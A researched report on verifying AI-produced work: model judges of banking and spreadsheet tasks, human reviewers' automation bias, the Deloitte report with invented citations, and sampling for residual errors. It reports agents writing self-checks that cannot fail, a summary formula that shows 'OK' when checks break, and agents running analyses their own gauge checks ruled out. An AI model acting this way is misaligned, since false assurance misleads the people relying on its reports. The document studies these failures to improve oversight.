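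The judge did better on planted errors. When the researchers added one clear violation at a time to correct workbooks, it missed only 3.4% of them. Violations in real work are evidently harder to recognise, so a company that tests a judge only on planted errors will probably overrate it.

### What the judge can open

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied AI judges of investment-banking work in more detail. Their dataset, BankerVerifierBench, came out in November 2026 and contains 2,464 criteria from 24 tasks, each with an AI agent's spreadsheets, slides and other files. Two practising bankers independently graded every criterion and agreed on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other verdicts.

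The researchers, who work at Handshake AI, compared three existing judges with their own, called Gandalf. One of the existing judges, AutoRubric, receives a record of everything the agent did but cannot open the finished files. Gandalf can open them, run code on them and choose what to inspect for each criterion. It works on a copy, so that it can't alter what it is grading. Their error rates varied with the kind of check:

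| Kind of check | AutoRubric (no files) | Gandalf (files) |
|---|---|---|
| A stated figure matches its source | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Required sections and files are present | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| A calculated figure is right | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| A value agrees across sheets or files | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| The accounting logic is sound | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| The presentation is right | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| All criteria | 11.1% | 9.2% |

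AutoRubric's pattern comes from what the record of an agent's actions shows. If an agent types a purchase price into a cell, the record contains the price, and the judge can compare it with the source. But no single action shows whether every cost in the finished spreadsheet has the right sign, because that depends on how multiple cells work together. The Princeton benchmark's legal checker had similar trouble with page numbers that were missing from its copies of the opinions.

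Opening the files seems to have helped most with calculations and accounting logic. It made little difference to presentation and none to tracing values between files, where every judge did poorly. But the two judges differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of file access. Agent-as-a-Judge, which could also open files, had the highest error rate of the four judges, at 18.5%. It followed a more rigid series of steps and used its own tools to read the files.

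The files an agent produces don't always contain the evidence a judge needs. For example, they may not show that the agent sent a message, but a record of its actions can. On a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and making bookings, a judge that worked from text extracted from the files was wrong on 21.8% of the criteria, compared with 7.6% for AutoRubric and 5.3% for Gandalf.

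Dücker and colleagues also tested whether written guidance on banking conventions improved Gandalf's verdicts. The guidance made the judge stricter, raising recall by 2.4 percentage points and lowering precision by 3.0, with no clear change in the combined score. Tools for looking up market data and company filings made no clear difference either. Guidance and tools may matter more elsewhere, because many of the criteria in this test already state the expected answer, such as a figure within 5% of $102.1 billion.

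These judges are cheap but less reliable than a banker. Gandalf graded the whole dataset with one of the smaller models for $9.81, or about 0.4 cents per criterion. Two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is about 4% each, plus any cases where both were wrong. Gandalf's 9.2% is probably around twice that.

### Altered evidence

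In both of these studies, the judge knew which criterion to check. A September 2026 experiment on computer networks tested whether a judge would notice faults in the evidence itself, which is harder. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) built a system in which AI agents change network settings and other software collects evidence that the change worked. A fixed-rule check and a model judge must both accept the evidence before the system marks the job as finished.

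In one test, researchers took six defect-free evidence files and made four altered versions of each. Each altered version had one visible defect that the system's existing rules did not cover. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged each file three times. They accepted all six originals and all 24 altered versions. A short program with rules for the four defects accepted the six originals and rejected all 24 altered versions.

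The comparison favours the program, because its authors knew the four defects in advance and the models did not. It would miss a fifth kind of defect entirely. The files also came from only six situations, and larger models might have done better. The result is still useful, because each of the four defects has an equivalent in ordinary office work that a person could describe in one line. Here they are for a bank reconciliation at the end of September:

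| Defect in the network evidence | Bookkeeping equivalent | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated snapshot | August's bank statement supports September's balance | The statement date must be 30 September |
| Output from a command outside the plan | The balance comes from an unapproved report | The report must be on the approved list |
| A later observation contradicts it | The bank has since issued a corrected statement | No later statement may show a different balance |
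| A summary labelled as raw data | Somebody's typed summary is labelled as a bank statement | The file must come directly from the bank |

A model judge may accept August's statement because the balance looks plausible, without checking the date. A fixed rule only has to compare two dates. Once a defect has been described this precisely, there is little reason to rely on a model to find it.

People can add to the list of known defects as they find new ones. If a reviewer discovers that a model judge accepted an old statement, a programmer can write a rule for it and test the rule on past work, including correct work, because a badly chosen rule can flag everything, as the extra rules for financial statements did. The judge then only has to grade the criteria that nobody has managed to write as rules.

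### Checks that agents write for themselves

Agents also build checks into their own work, and these can give false reassurance. In one MBABench-2.0 task, GPT-6 Astra forecast a figure as the average of its values over the past five years. It then added a check that the forecast was within the range of those five values. An average always is, so the check can never fail.

Many of the workbooks also had a summary cell that shows "OK" if all the individual checks pass. Grok 4.6 wrote this one:

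```
=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")
```

The summary formula counts the cells that contain "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. But a check that breaks shows an error such as `#VALUE!` instead of "FAIL", so the formula does not count it. If every check in the column broke, the summary would still show "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found the same kind of fault in dozens of workbooks from several agents. A safer formula counts the checks that passed and shows "OK" only if that count equals the total number of checks.

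Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well agents find their own mistakes. They ran ten agents on a set of technical computing tasks and used model judges to identify when each agent first had a complete solution. They then recreated that solution and ran the benchmark's official tests on it to see whether the agent's own checks had given the correct result.

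The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases, but they detected only 61.43% of their wrong solutions. When a check did report an error, it was right 92.65% of the time. The averages imply roughly the following for 100 first solutions:

| | Agent finds an error | Agent finds no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| Correct solutions | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

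Only 28 of the 55 solutions that passed the agent's own checks were correct (the study's exact average was 51.52%). An agent's statement that it has tested its work is therefore weak evidence that the work is right, at least on tasks this hard. Passing would be stronger evidence on easier tasks, where most first solutions are correct.

Self-checking was still worth doing. The agents fixed about half of the errors they detected, and the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points from the first complete version to the last.

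A check can also work perfectly without affecting what the agent does next. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models tasks from factory quality control, where an analyst must confirm that a measuring gauge is reliable before using its measurements. Under one common rule, the gauge must account for at most 30% of the variation in the study and distinguish at least five categories. If the gauge fails, the analyst should stop the analysis or fix the gauge, because any conclusion about the parts it measured would be unsound.

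The models made the right decision 92% of the time when the evidence allowed the next step, but only 19% of the time when it didn't. In 174 cases, a model calculated the warning figure correctly, reported it and then ran the analysis that the figure ruled out. The strict scoring counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent never uses the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of such decisions, with a range of 31% to 61%.

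Telling the agents they were allowed to stop helped some of them. The top-ranked agent's correct decisions to hold back rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Ordinary software can instead withhold the data for the next step until the check has passed. That doesn't work if both steps use the same data, as they often did in these tasks.

### Errors that judges share

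An agent that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error. A different model might not, so some companies use several judges. How much this helps depends on how often the judges miss the same errors. If two judges each miss 11.1% of violations, about 1.2% will get past both judges if their misses are unrelated, but the full 11.1% will if they miss exactly the same violations.

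Running the same judge several times removes only the errors that vary from run to run. At least two of three runs were right on 217 of the 218 planted violations and correct counterparts in the MBABench-2.0 test. In the network experiment, the two judges gave the same verdict on each file all three times, so repeating the test corrected none of the 24 misses. Combining the two judges would not have helped either. But the experiment can't show whether their errors are related, because two judges that each miss everything will agree even if their errors are unrelated.

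Some evidence suggests that different agents make the same mistakes. In the DayMonthYear task, one question was how much cash had come in from shareholders in a period. The answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the total balance of shareholders' capital, 933.6 million. Some of these agents may run on the same model, so their errors may not be independent. Still, a judge that interpreted the question the same way would accept the wrong figure, and a company without an answer key would have no warning.

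A judge might also favour work from its own model. Poeltl and colleagues tested for this by regrading 303 workbooks with Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge. Fable's own workbooks scored 11.28 points below GPT-6 Astra's under the original judge and 11.58 points below under Fable. The 0.3-point difference is well within the margin of error, so there was no sign of favouritism. Fable was stricter than the original judge and gave workbooks scores about 1.9 points lower on average.

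This is reassuring about the rankings, but the judges may still miss the same errors. Both could overlook the same misread instruction in every workbook and still rank the agents in the same order. To find out, researchers would need to have experts grade the same work, then compare how often both judges miss an error with how often that would happen if their misses were unrelated. They would also need to compare each judge's misses on its own model's work with its misses on other models' work.

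### Judging research proposals

Some work has no answer key and few criteria that experts would accept. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Picking a poor direction can waste months, and the benefit of a good one may not be clear for years.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Based on these initial scores, the researchers' estimated agreement about which proposal was better was 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. Among preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement with a different pair of researchers was 68%, so the rise did not come merely from partners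 persuading each other.

The final benchmark keeps only 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points. Researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers. Each result has a margin of error of about ten points, so most of the models' results can't be distinguished from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on this benchmark, so a model that does well on those tests may still judge research poorly.

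The test may understate what both people and models can do. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable wrote little and had no web search. The answers are also the researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones succeed, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could occasionally be right.

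Models can also be too generous when they judge a proposal on its own. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares their verdicts on machine-learning proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B accepted every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the share caught to 55.6%, but the model then accepted only 74.4% of the sound proposals. The prompt changed the balance between misses and false alarms, much as guidance did for the banking judge, but the model still made many errors of both kinds.

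## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Expert review also has misses, false alarms and a cost. Researchers can measure the misses by planting errors in an AI system's work and counting how many the reviewers find. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this in July 2026 with an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and the experts caught 44% of the planted errors.

### Planted errors in video ratings

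Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored every video alone, then saw scores and reasons from a model judge running on Gemini 3 Flash. They rated their agreement with each of the judge's scores and could change their own. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to count. The instructions warned that the judge could be wrong but did not mention planted errors.

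The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Expert disagrees | Expert agrees or is neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 137 | 175 | 312 |
| Correct scores | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 233 | 1,039 | 1,272 |

The reviewers caught 44% of the wrong scores and mistakenly flagged 10% of the correct ones. About a quarter of all the scores were wrong, and 59% of the flagged scores were actually wrong. If only 5% of all the scores had been wrong, that 59% would have fallen to about 19%.

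The experts caught bigger errors more often. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 41% of the three-point errors, but still only 55% of the four-point errors, which turn the best possible score into the worst or the reverse.

The experts rarely changed their own scores: they did so 21% of the time when the judge was wrong and 17% when it was right. They had already scored the videos, so keeping their own score was often the right response to a bad one from the judge. Only about 11 of the 312 scores moved towards a planted error. The planted errors would do little harm if a school used the experts' own scores, but more than half would get through if it used the judge's scores unless an expert objected.

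Experts also make mistakes without any AI advice. One video wrongly placed DNA copying within a stage of cell division, when it happens beforehand. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge caught the error. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the judge's view. Part of that improvement may come from scoring the same videos twice, and the improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points with answer keys that don't use the AI's comments.

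### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer because a machine gave it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Aviation researchers described it first, and doctors have since provided much of the experimental evidence. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which software wrongly labelled heart recordings as showing an irregular rhythm, and clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases.

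*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making its first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
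|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

Training does not stop AI errors from misleading reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the patients. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage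 points.

That average covers all six patients, but the AI's advice contained errors for only three. If those errors didn't lower scores on the other cases, scores on the three with errors fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors chose to consult the AI, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

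A trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI model that reads slides of lung tissue, found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that only 12 readings met its strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The 120 errors were the model's own, not planted. Many were probably on difficult slides that some pathologists would have misread without advice, and in those cases the advice did not make the reading worse.

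Applying these results to law and accounting takes some guesswork. A lawyer or accountant can usually go back to the source documents, which a radiologist with one image can't do, but may also have far more pages to check. The large audit firms may not know how well their own reviewers catch AI errors. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) mentions a June 2025 warning from the UK's accountancy regulator that the Big Four firms were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

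### Checking a draft and doing the work

An accountant who records the $48,000 roof payment from scratch has to open the contractor's invoice to find out what work the money paid for. A reviewer who knows the rules on assets equally well may never open it, because the finished entry already shows a roofing contractor, a plausible amount and the word "repairs".

A reviewer can ask the same question, but then has to redo much of the work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded 48 people doing 16 office and technical tasks with whatever tools they liked. People who used AI to help with steps in their usual way of working were 24.3% faster. Those who handed the work over to AI were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the result. People chose how to use AI, so some of the difference may come from the tasks or the people.

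*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify. Reviewers may do the same, which is a problem because the errors that automatic checks leave for people tend to take the most effort to verify.

Fatigue probably makes reviewers even worse at catching AI errors. The registration for one trial with doctors, Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists long shifts, financial pressure to work quickly and a diffuse sense of responsibility among the reasons people accept AI advice uncritically. The experiments above hardly test the effect of fatigue, since six patients in 75 minutes is a light load compared with a brief containing hundreds of citations.

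Errors are also far more common in the experiments than in most real work. In the mammogram and diagnosis experiments, about a third to a half of the advice was wrong. A bookkeeper who has just approved 200 correct entries has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Doctors similarly stop reading prescribing alerts that are usually wrong. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the experiments.

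### The Deloitte report

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on the computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare, for example by pausing their payments. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for A$440,000. It contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court case.

In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained how this happened. With the client's consent, the team had used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, the team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte had trained every member of the team to review AI output against the source materials. Their review corrected some errors but missed others.

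There was little time for a careful review. According to emails later released by the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the plan on 1 July was to send comments to Deloitte by the end of 2 July. Deloitte would go through the edits on 3 July, and the final report is dated 4 July.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication. Rudge noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, whose title was outside Crawford's field. Rudge told Accounting Times that the titles were obviously fake to someone who knew the work of the colleagues named as authors. The nonexistent book also appears in the second footnote of a shorter statement that Deloitte wrote for the same project, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Independent Review of Targeted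 Compliance Framework*.

*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) lists most of the errors below. The journal articles come from Deloitte's letter, and the misused books come from The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*.

| Error | How to find it | Would a simple lookup do? |
|---|---|---|
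| Two nonexistent works by Crawford, with a dozen references to them | Search a library catalogue | Yes |
| A nonexistent report by a Swedish professor | Search for the title | Yes |
| Two journal articles that appeared to be incorrect | Turn to the stated volume and page | Yes |
| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court document that has no paragraph 25 | Open the document | Yes |
| "Justice Davis" instead of Justice Davies | Compare with the court's record | Yes |
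| Real books cited for conclusions that don't fit them | Read the books | No |

None of these lookups requires knowledge of welfare law. The team could have checked the citations even faster, because it had given the AI tool a complete list of sources. If that list contained only real works, ordinary software could have flagged every work in the finished footnotes that was not on it.

Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of its fee, according to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier, the firm had written that its review followed its training and policies, so it seems to have changed its mind about whether that review was good enough. The government published a corrected report in October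 2025 and another in February 2026 (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Rudge was unconvinced, pointing out in *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* that the corrected version replaced single invented references with five or more new ones each. If each claim had originally come from a particular source, one replacement should have been enough.

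### Twice the code and a flat revert rate

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set out to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mostly used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. The records don't show which models these tools ran on, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out during the study.

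| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier work fell slightly.

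Some evidence suggests that human review stayed effective. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same developers and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging, so reviewers were not simply approving AI code without checking it. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

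But the revert rate is a poor measure of review. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Code that works but is hard to maintain, which METR's maintainers often rejected, may never be reverted. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old or new bugs.

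The revert rate also depends on both code quality and review quality. Suppose 10% of changes used to be faulty and reviewers caught half of them, so 5% of changes were merged with a fault. If AI tools reduced the faulty share to 7% but reviewers caught only 30% of those, about 4.9% would still be merged with a fault. The revert rate would barely change even though review had become much weaker. Automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch.

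He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, which seems right. To find out whether human review got worse, the company could ask experienced engineers to re-examine a random sample of changes merged before and after the target, without telling them the dates.

Review is also limited in software development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Somebody other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to how reviewers treat AI code. Among the heaviest users of AI agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, and it later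 fell below 30%.

### Remedies

**Showing sources beside claims.** A reviewer with the source at hand can check a claim faster, but a source that looks relevant can also make a wrong claim more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the passages worked in both directions:

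| | No passage seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first: doctor held firm | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

A passage can be about the right disease without containing the fact needed to answer the question, just as a legal brief can cite a real case that does not support its argument. The numbers in the bottom row are small. The doctors also judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have already accepted it and read the passages generously. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software could indicate whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject, but they have not tested this.

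Explanations of an AI's reasoning do not always help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

**Reviewers can be asked for their own answer before they see the AI's.** Once they have committed to an answer, they will notice when the AI's is different. The video raters and the dermatologists both answered first, and the raters seldom moved towards a planted error. But neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so the benefit of answering first is unclear. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

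Answering first takes almost as long as doing the work. A company can limit the time by asking for an independent answer only on the main decision. For the roof, an accountant could read the invoice and write down "asset" or "repair" before seeing the AI system's entry.

**Seeding known errors.** A company can plant errors in its own work, as the researchers did, to estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. Suppose it hides 40 errors in a year's ledger entries, and the reviewers find 18 of them along with 27 real errors. They have caught 45% of the planted errors. If they are equally good at finding real ones, there were about 60 real errors (27 ÷ 0.45), and about 33 remain in the ledger. With only 40 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be between 45 and 88.

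The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. In the spreadsheet benchmark MBABench-2.0, the model judge missed far fewer planted errors than real ones. A company that tested its staff with planted errors that were too easy to find would underestimate how many real errors they had missed. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, but the planted-error experiments here measured recall and did not test that. Somebody must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all afterwards.

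**Narrowing what reviewers look at** is the remedy with the best direct evidence, from a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* again used six invented patients, with deliberate errors in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

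In the earlier trial in Pakistan, the damage from faulty advice was 14 points, so the cues may recover about half of it, though the two trials used different models. The doctors saw both cues together, so the effect of the traffic light alone is unknown. If all three models make the same mistake, the traffic light shows green for a wrong recommendation, and the doctor has even less reason to question it.

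### Whether imperfect review is worth it

A reviewer who misses more than half of the errors can still save a company a lot of money. Suppose that reading a ledger entry costs $3, following up a false alarm costs $20, and an error that nobody catches costs $2,000. With the recall and false-alarm rate from the video study, 1,000 entries give these results:

| | 50 entries wrong | 5 entries wrong |
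|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 22 | 2.2 |
| Losses avoided | $44,000 | $4,400 |
| Cost of reading | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $1,900 | $1,990 |
| Net benefit | $39,100 | −$590 |

Review is worthwhile when one entry in 20 is wrong. As the AI system makes fewer errors, the same review eventually costs more than it saves, unless the remaining errors are unusually expensive.

A second reviewer, like a second model judge, often misses the same things as the first. All 12 experts overlooked the same thing in the DNA video, and five or six tax reviewers overlooked the misplaced minus sign.

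Review can make the work worse when the AI system is more accurate than the reviewer. The dermatologists got 82.6% of their answers right with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 86.4% right on the larger pool of questions from which theirs were drawn. On these exam questions, accepting every AI answer would probably have produced slightly better results than letting the doctors overrule it. The doctors might still have caught the most dangerous errors, but these scores don't measure how dangerous an error is.

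The other danger is false assurance. Suppose a ledger has 50 errors, and an auditor who believes no one has checked it would find 60% of them, leaving 20. If a reviewer first catches 22, the auditor starts with 28. But if the auditor sees the word "reviewed", does fewer tests and finds only 20% of those 28, about 22 errors remain, which is more than if the company had not paid for the review.

Something similar may have happened with the Deloitte report. The firm reviewed it and the department had a chance to comment, but each may have assumed that the other had opened the sources. A sign-off that states what the reviewer did, such as "I opened every cited source", would reduce this risk because the next person would know what still needs checking.

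## Deciding what an expert must review

A company with automatic checks and a qualified reviewer still has to decide which items the reviewer sees. Reviewing everything takes the most time, most of it spent on work that was already right. The best choice depends on which errors the automatic checks miss.

### Errors left after a check and a review

Residual error is the error that remains after checks and reviews. To estimate it, a company has to separate the errors a fixed-rule check can detect from those it can't. For example, a hypothetical batch of 1,000 ledger entries has 40 mechanical errors, such as an amount that differs from the invoice, and 10 judgement errors, such as a new roof recorded as a repair. The check finds 95% of the mechanical errors and none of the judgement errors, which leaves 12. An accountant then reads every entry that passed and finds half of those errors, so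 6 remain.

| | Mechanical errors | Judgement errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the batch | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| After the check | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| After the accountant | 1 | 5 | 6 |

As a formula:

> errors left = M × (1 − c) × (1 − r) + J × (1 − r)

M is the number of mechanical errors and J is the number of judgement errors. The check finds a share c of the mechanical errors, and the reviewer finds a share r of all the errors that remain. The formula assumes that somebody corrects every error found and adds no new ones.

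The error rate has fallen from 5% to 0.6%, but five of the six remaining errors are judgement errors, compared with one in five at the start. Even a perfect check would leave five errors, so improving it further would achieve little. If the accountant found 60% of the errors instead of half, 4.8 would remain without any change to the check.

More errors remain if the check and the accountant miss the same things. For example, the check may have missed the two mechanical errors because the invoices were not in the file, and six of the judgement errors may also depend on missing documents. The accountant works from the same file and so could not find those eight errors. Finding half of the other four would leave ten errors, not six. A test with complete files would still give the accountant a score of 50%, so the r in the formula has to be measured on errors that the check missed, in the reviewer's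 actual working conditions.

False alarms also raise residual error, because they use up the reviewer's time. Say the accountant has 30 hours for the batch, needs ten minutes to deal with a flagged entry and three to read an unflagged one, and starts with the flags:

| Correct entries wrongly flagged | Total flags | Hours on flags | Unflagged entries read | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 9.5 | 410 of 943 | About 9 |
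| 10% | 133 | 22 | 157 of 867 | About 11 |
| 20% | 228 | 30, with 48 flags still open | None | About 20 |

In the last row, the accountant runs out of time with eight detected errors still to review, and never looks for the judgement errors.

### Choosing what a person sees

Having a person review every item makes sense while an AI system is new, or where a single error could do serious harm. Elsewhere it can slow the work down without improving it. In AAT Comment's *How accounting professionals can stay confident, accountable and compliant*, Lucy Cohen, president of the UK's Association of Accounting Technicians, describes a trial on the books of very small businesses. A fixed-rule system that sent people only the exceptions took 12 minutes per client per month, while manual bookkeeping took 71. When qualified accountants ran each stage themselves under the same rules, the work took 49 minutes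 and error rates rose to between 1% and 3%. Cohen says this was 32 to 96 times the automated rate, which implies an automated rate of about 0.03%.

The trial was Cohen's own, and the interview doesn't give the number of clients. The accountants were operating the system, which is different from reviewing its output. The system was also not a generative AI model. Cohen would let a generative model suggest ledger entries but not write them to the ledger, and fixed rules or a qualified person would decide on each suggestion.

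With a threshold, a person reviews the items where an error would be most serious. An accountant might read every entry above $10,000, which would include the $48,000 roof. But the chance of an error matters as much as its size. If a $48,000 entry has a 2% chance of being wrong and a $3,000 entry has a 40% chance, the expected errors are $960 and $1,200, so the accountant should check the smaller entry first. Thresholds also miss small errors that repeat. An AI system that misclassifies one supplier's $900 invoice every week gets $46,800 wrong in a year, though each entry is far below the threshold. In medicine and law, the threshold often has to be based on harm instead of money, because a wrong dose for a child may cost only a few dollars to dispense.

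Another method is to have two AI models classify each entry separately and show the accountant only the entries on which they differ. The accountant then sees the entry for the roof if one model classifies it as an asset and the other as a repair. But if both models make the same mistake on six of the ten judgement errors, the accountant will see at most the other four.

A company can also have a person review the items on which a model reports low confidence. It should first test the confidence scores on entries with known answers. About 95% of the entries scored at 95% should be right. Scores that pass this test can still be unreliable for particular kinds of item. If a side letter is missing from a contract file, the model may be confident because everything in the file is consistent. Cohen warns that a model that misclassifies a supplier tends to do so for every client, so the wrong entries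 look normal when compared with each other.

A random sample gives every entry the same chance of selection, so it can catch errors in small, ordinary entries that both models got wrong with high confidence. It also lets reviewers estimate how many errors the other methods miss. If a reviewer finds a misclassified supplier in the sample, software can list all of that supplier's other entries within seconds.

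### What a clean sample proves

An accountant picks 59 entries at random and finds no errors. If 5% of all the entries were wrong, each pick would have a 95% chance of being right, and the chance of 59 right ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So either the error rate is below about 5% or the accountant has been unusually lucky. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Stricter limits need much larger samples:

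| Error rate to rule out | Clean items needed | Clean items needed if the reviewer finds only half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean items, so 300 clean items put the rate below about 1%.

Five per cent is a loose limit for a ledger. In the invented batch, 12 errors remain in 962 entries after someone corrects the ones the check found. A random sample of 59 entries would miss all 12 about 47% of the time, so a clean sample would be weak evidence that the ledger is fine.

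The last column of the table matters because reviewers miss errors, as the planted-error experiments showed. If the accountant notices only half of the errors in the sample, finding none in 59 entries means only that the error rate is below about 10%. A bigger sample can make up for missed errors, but not for errors the accountant cannot see. If nobody scanned the supplier's side letters, checking even 10,000 entries won't uncover mistakes that depend on those letters.

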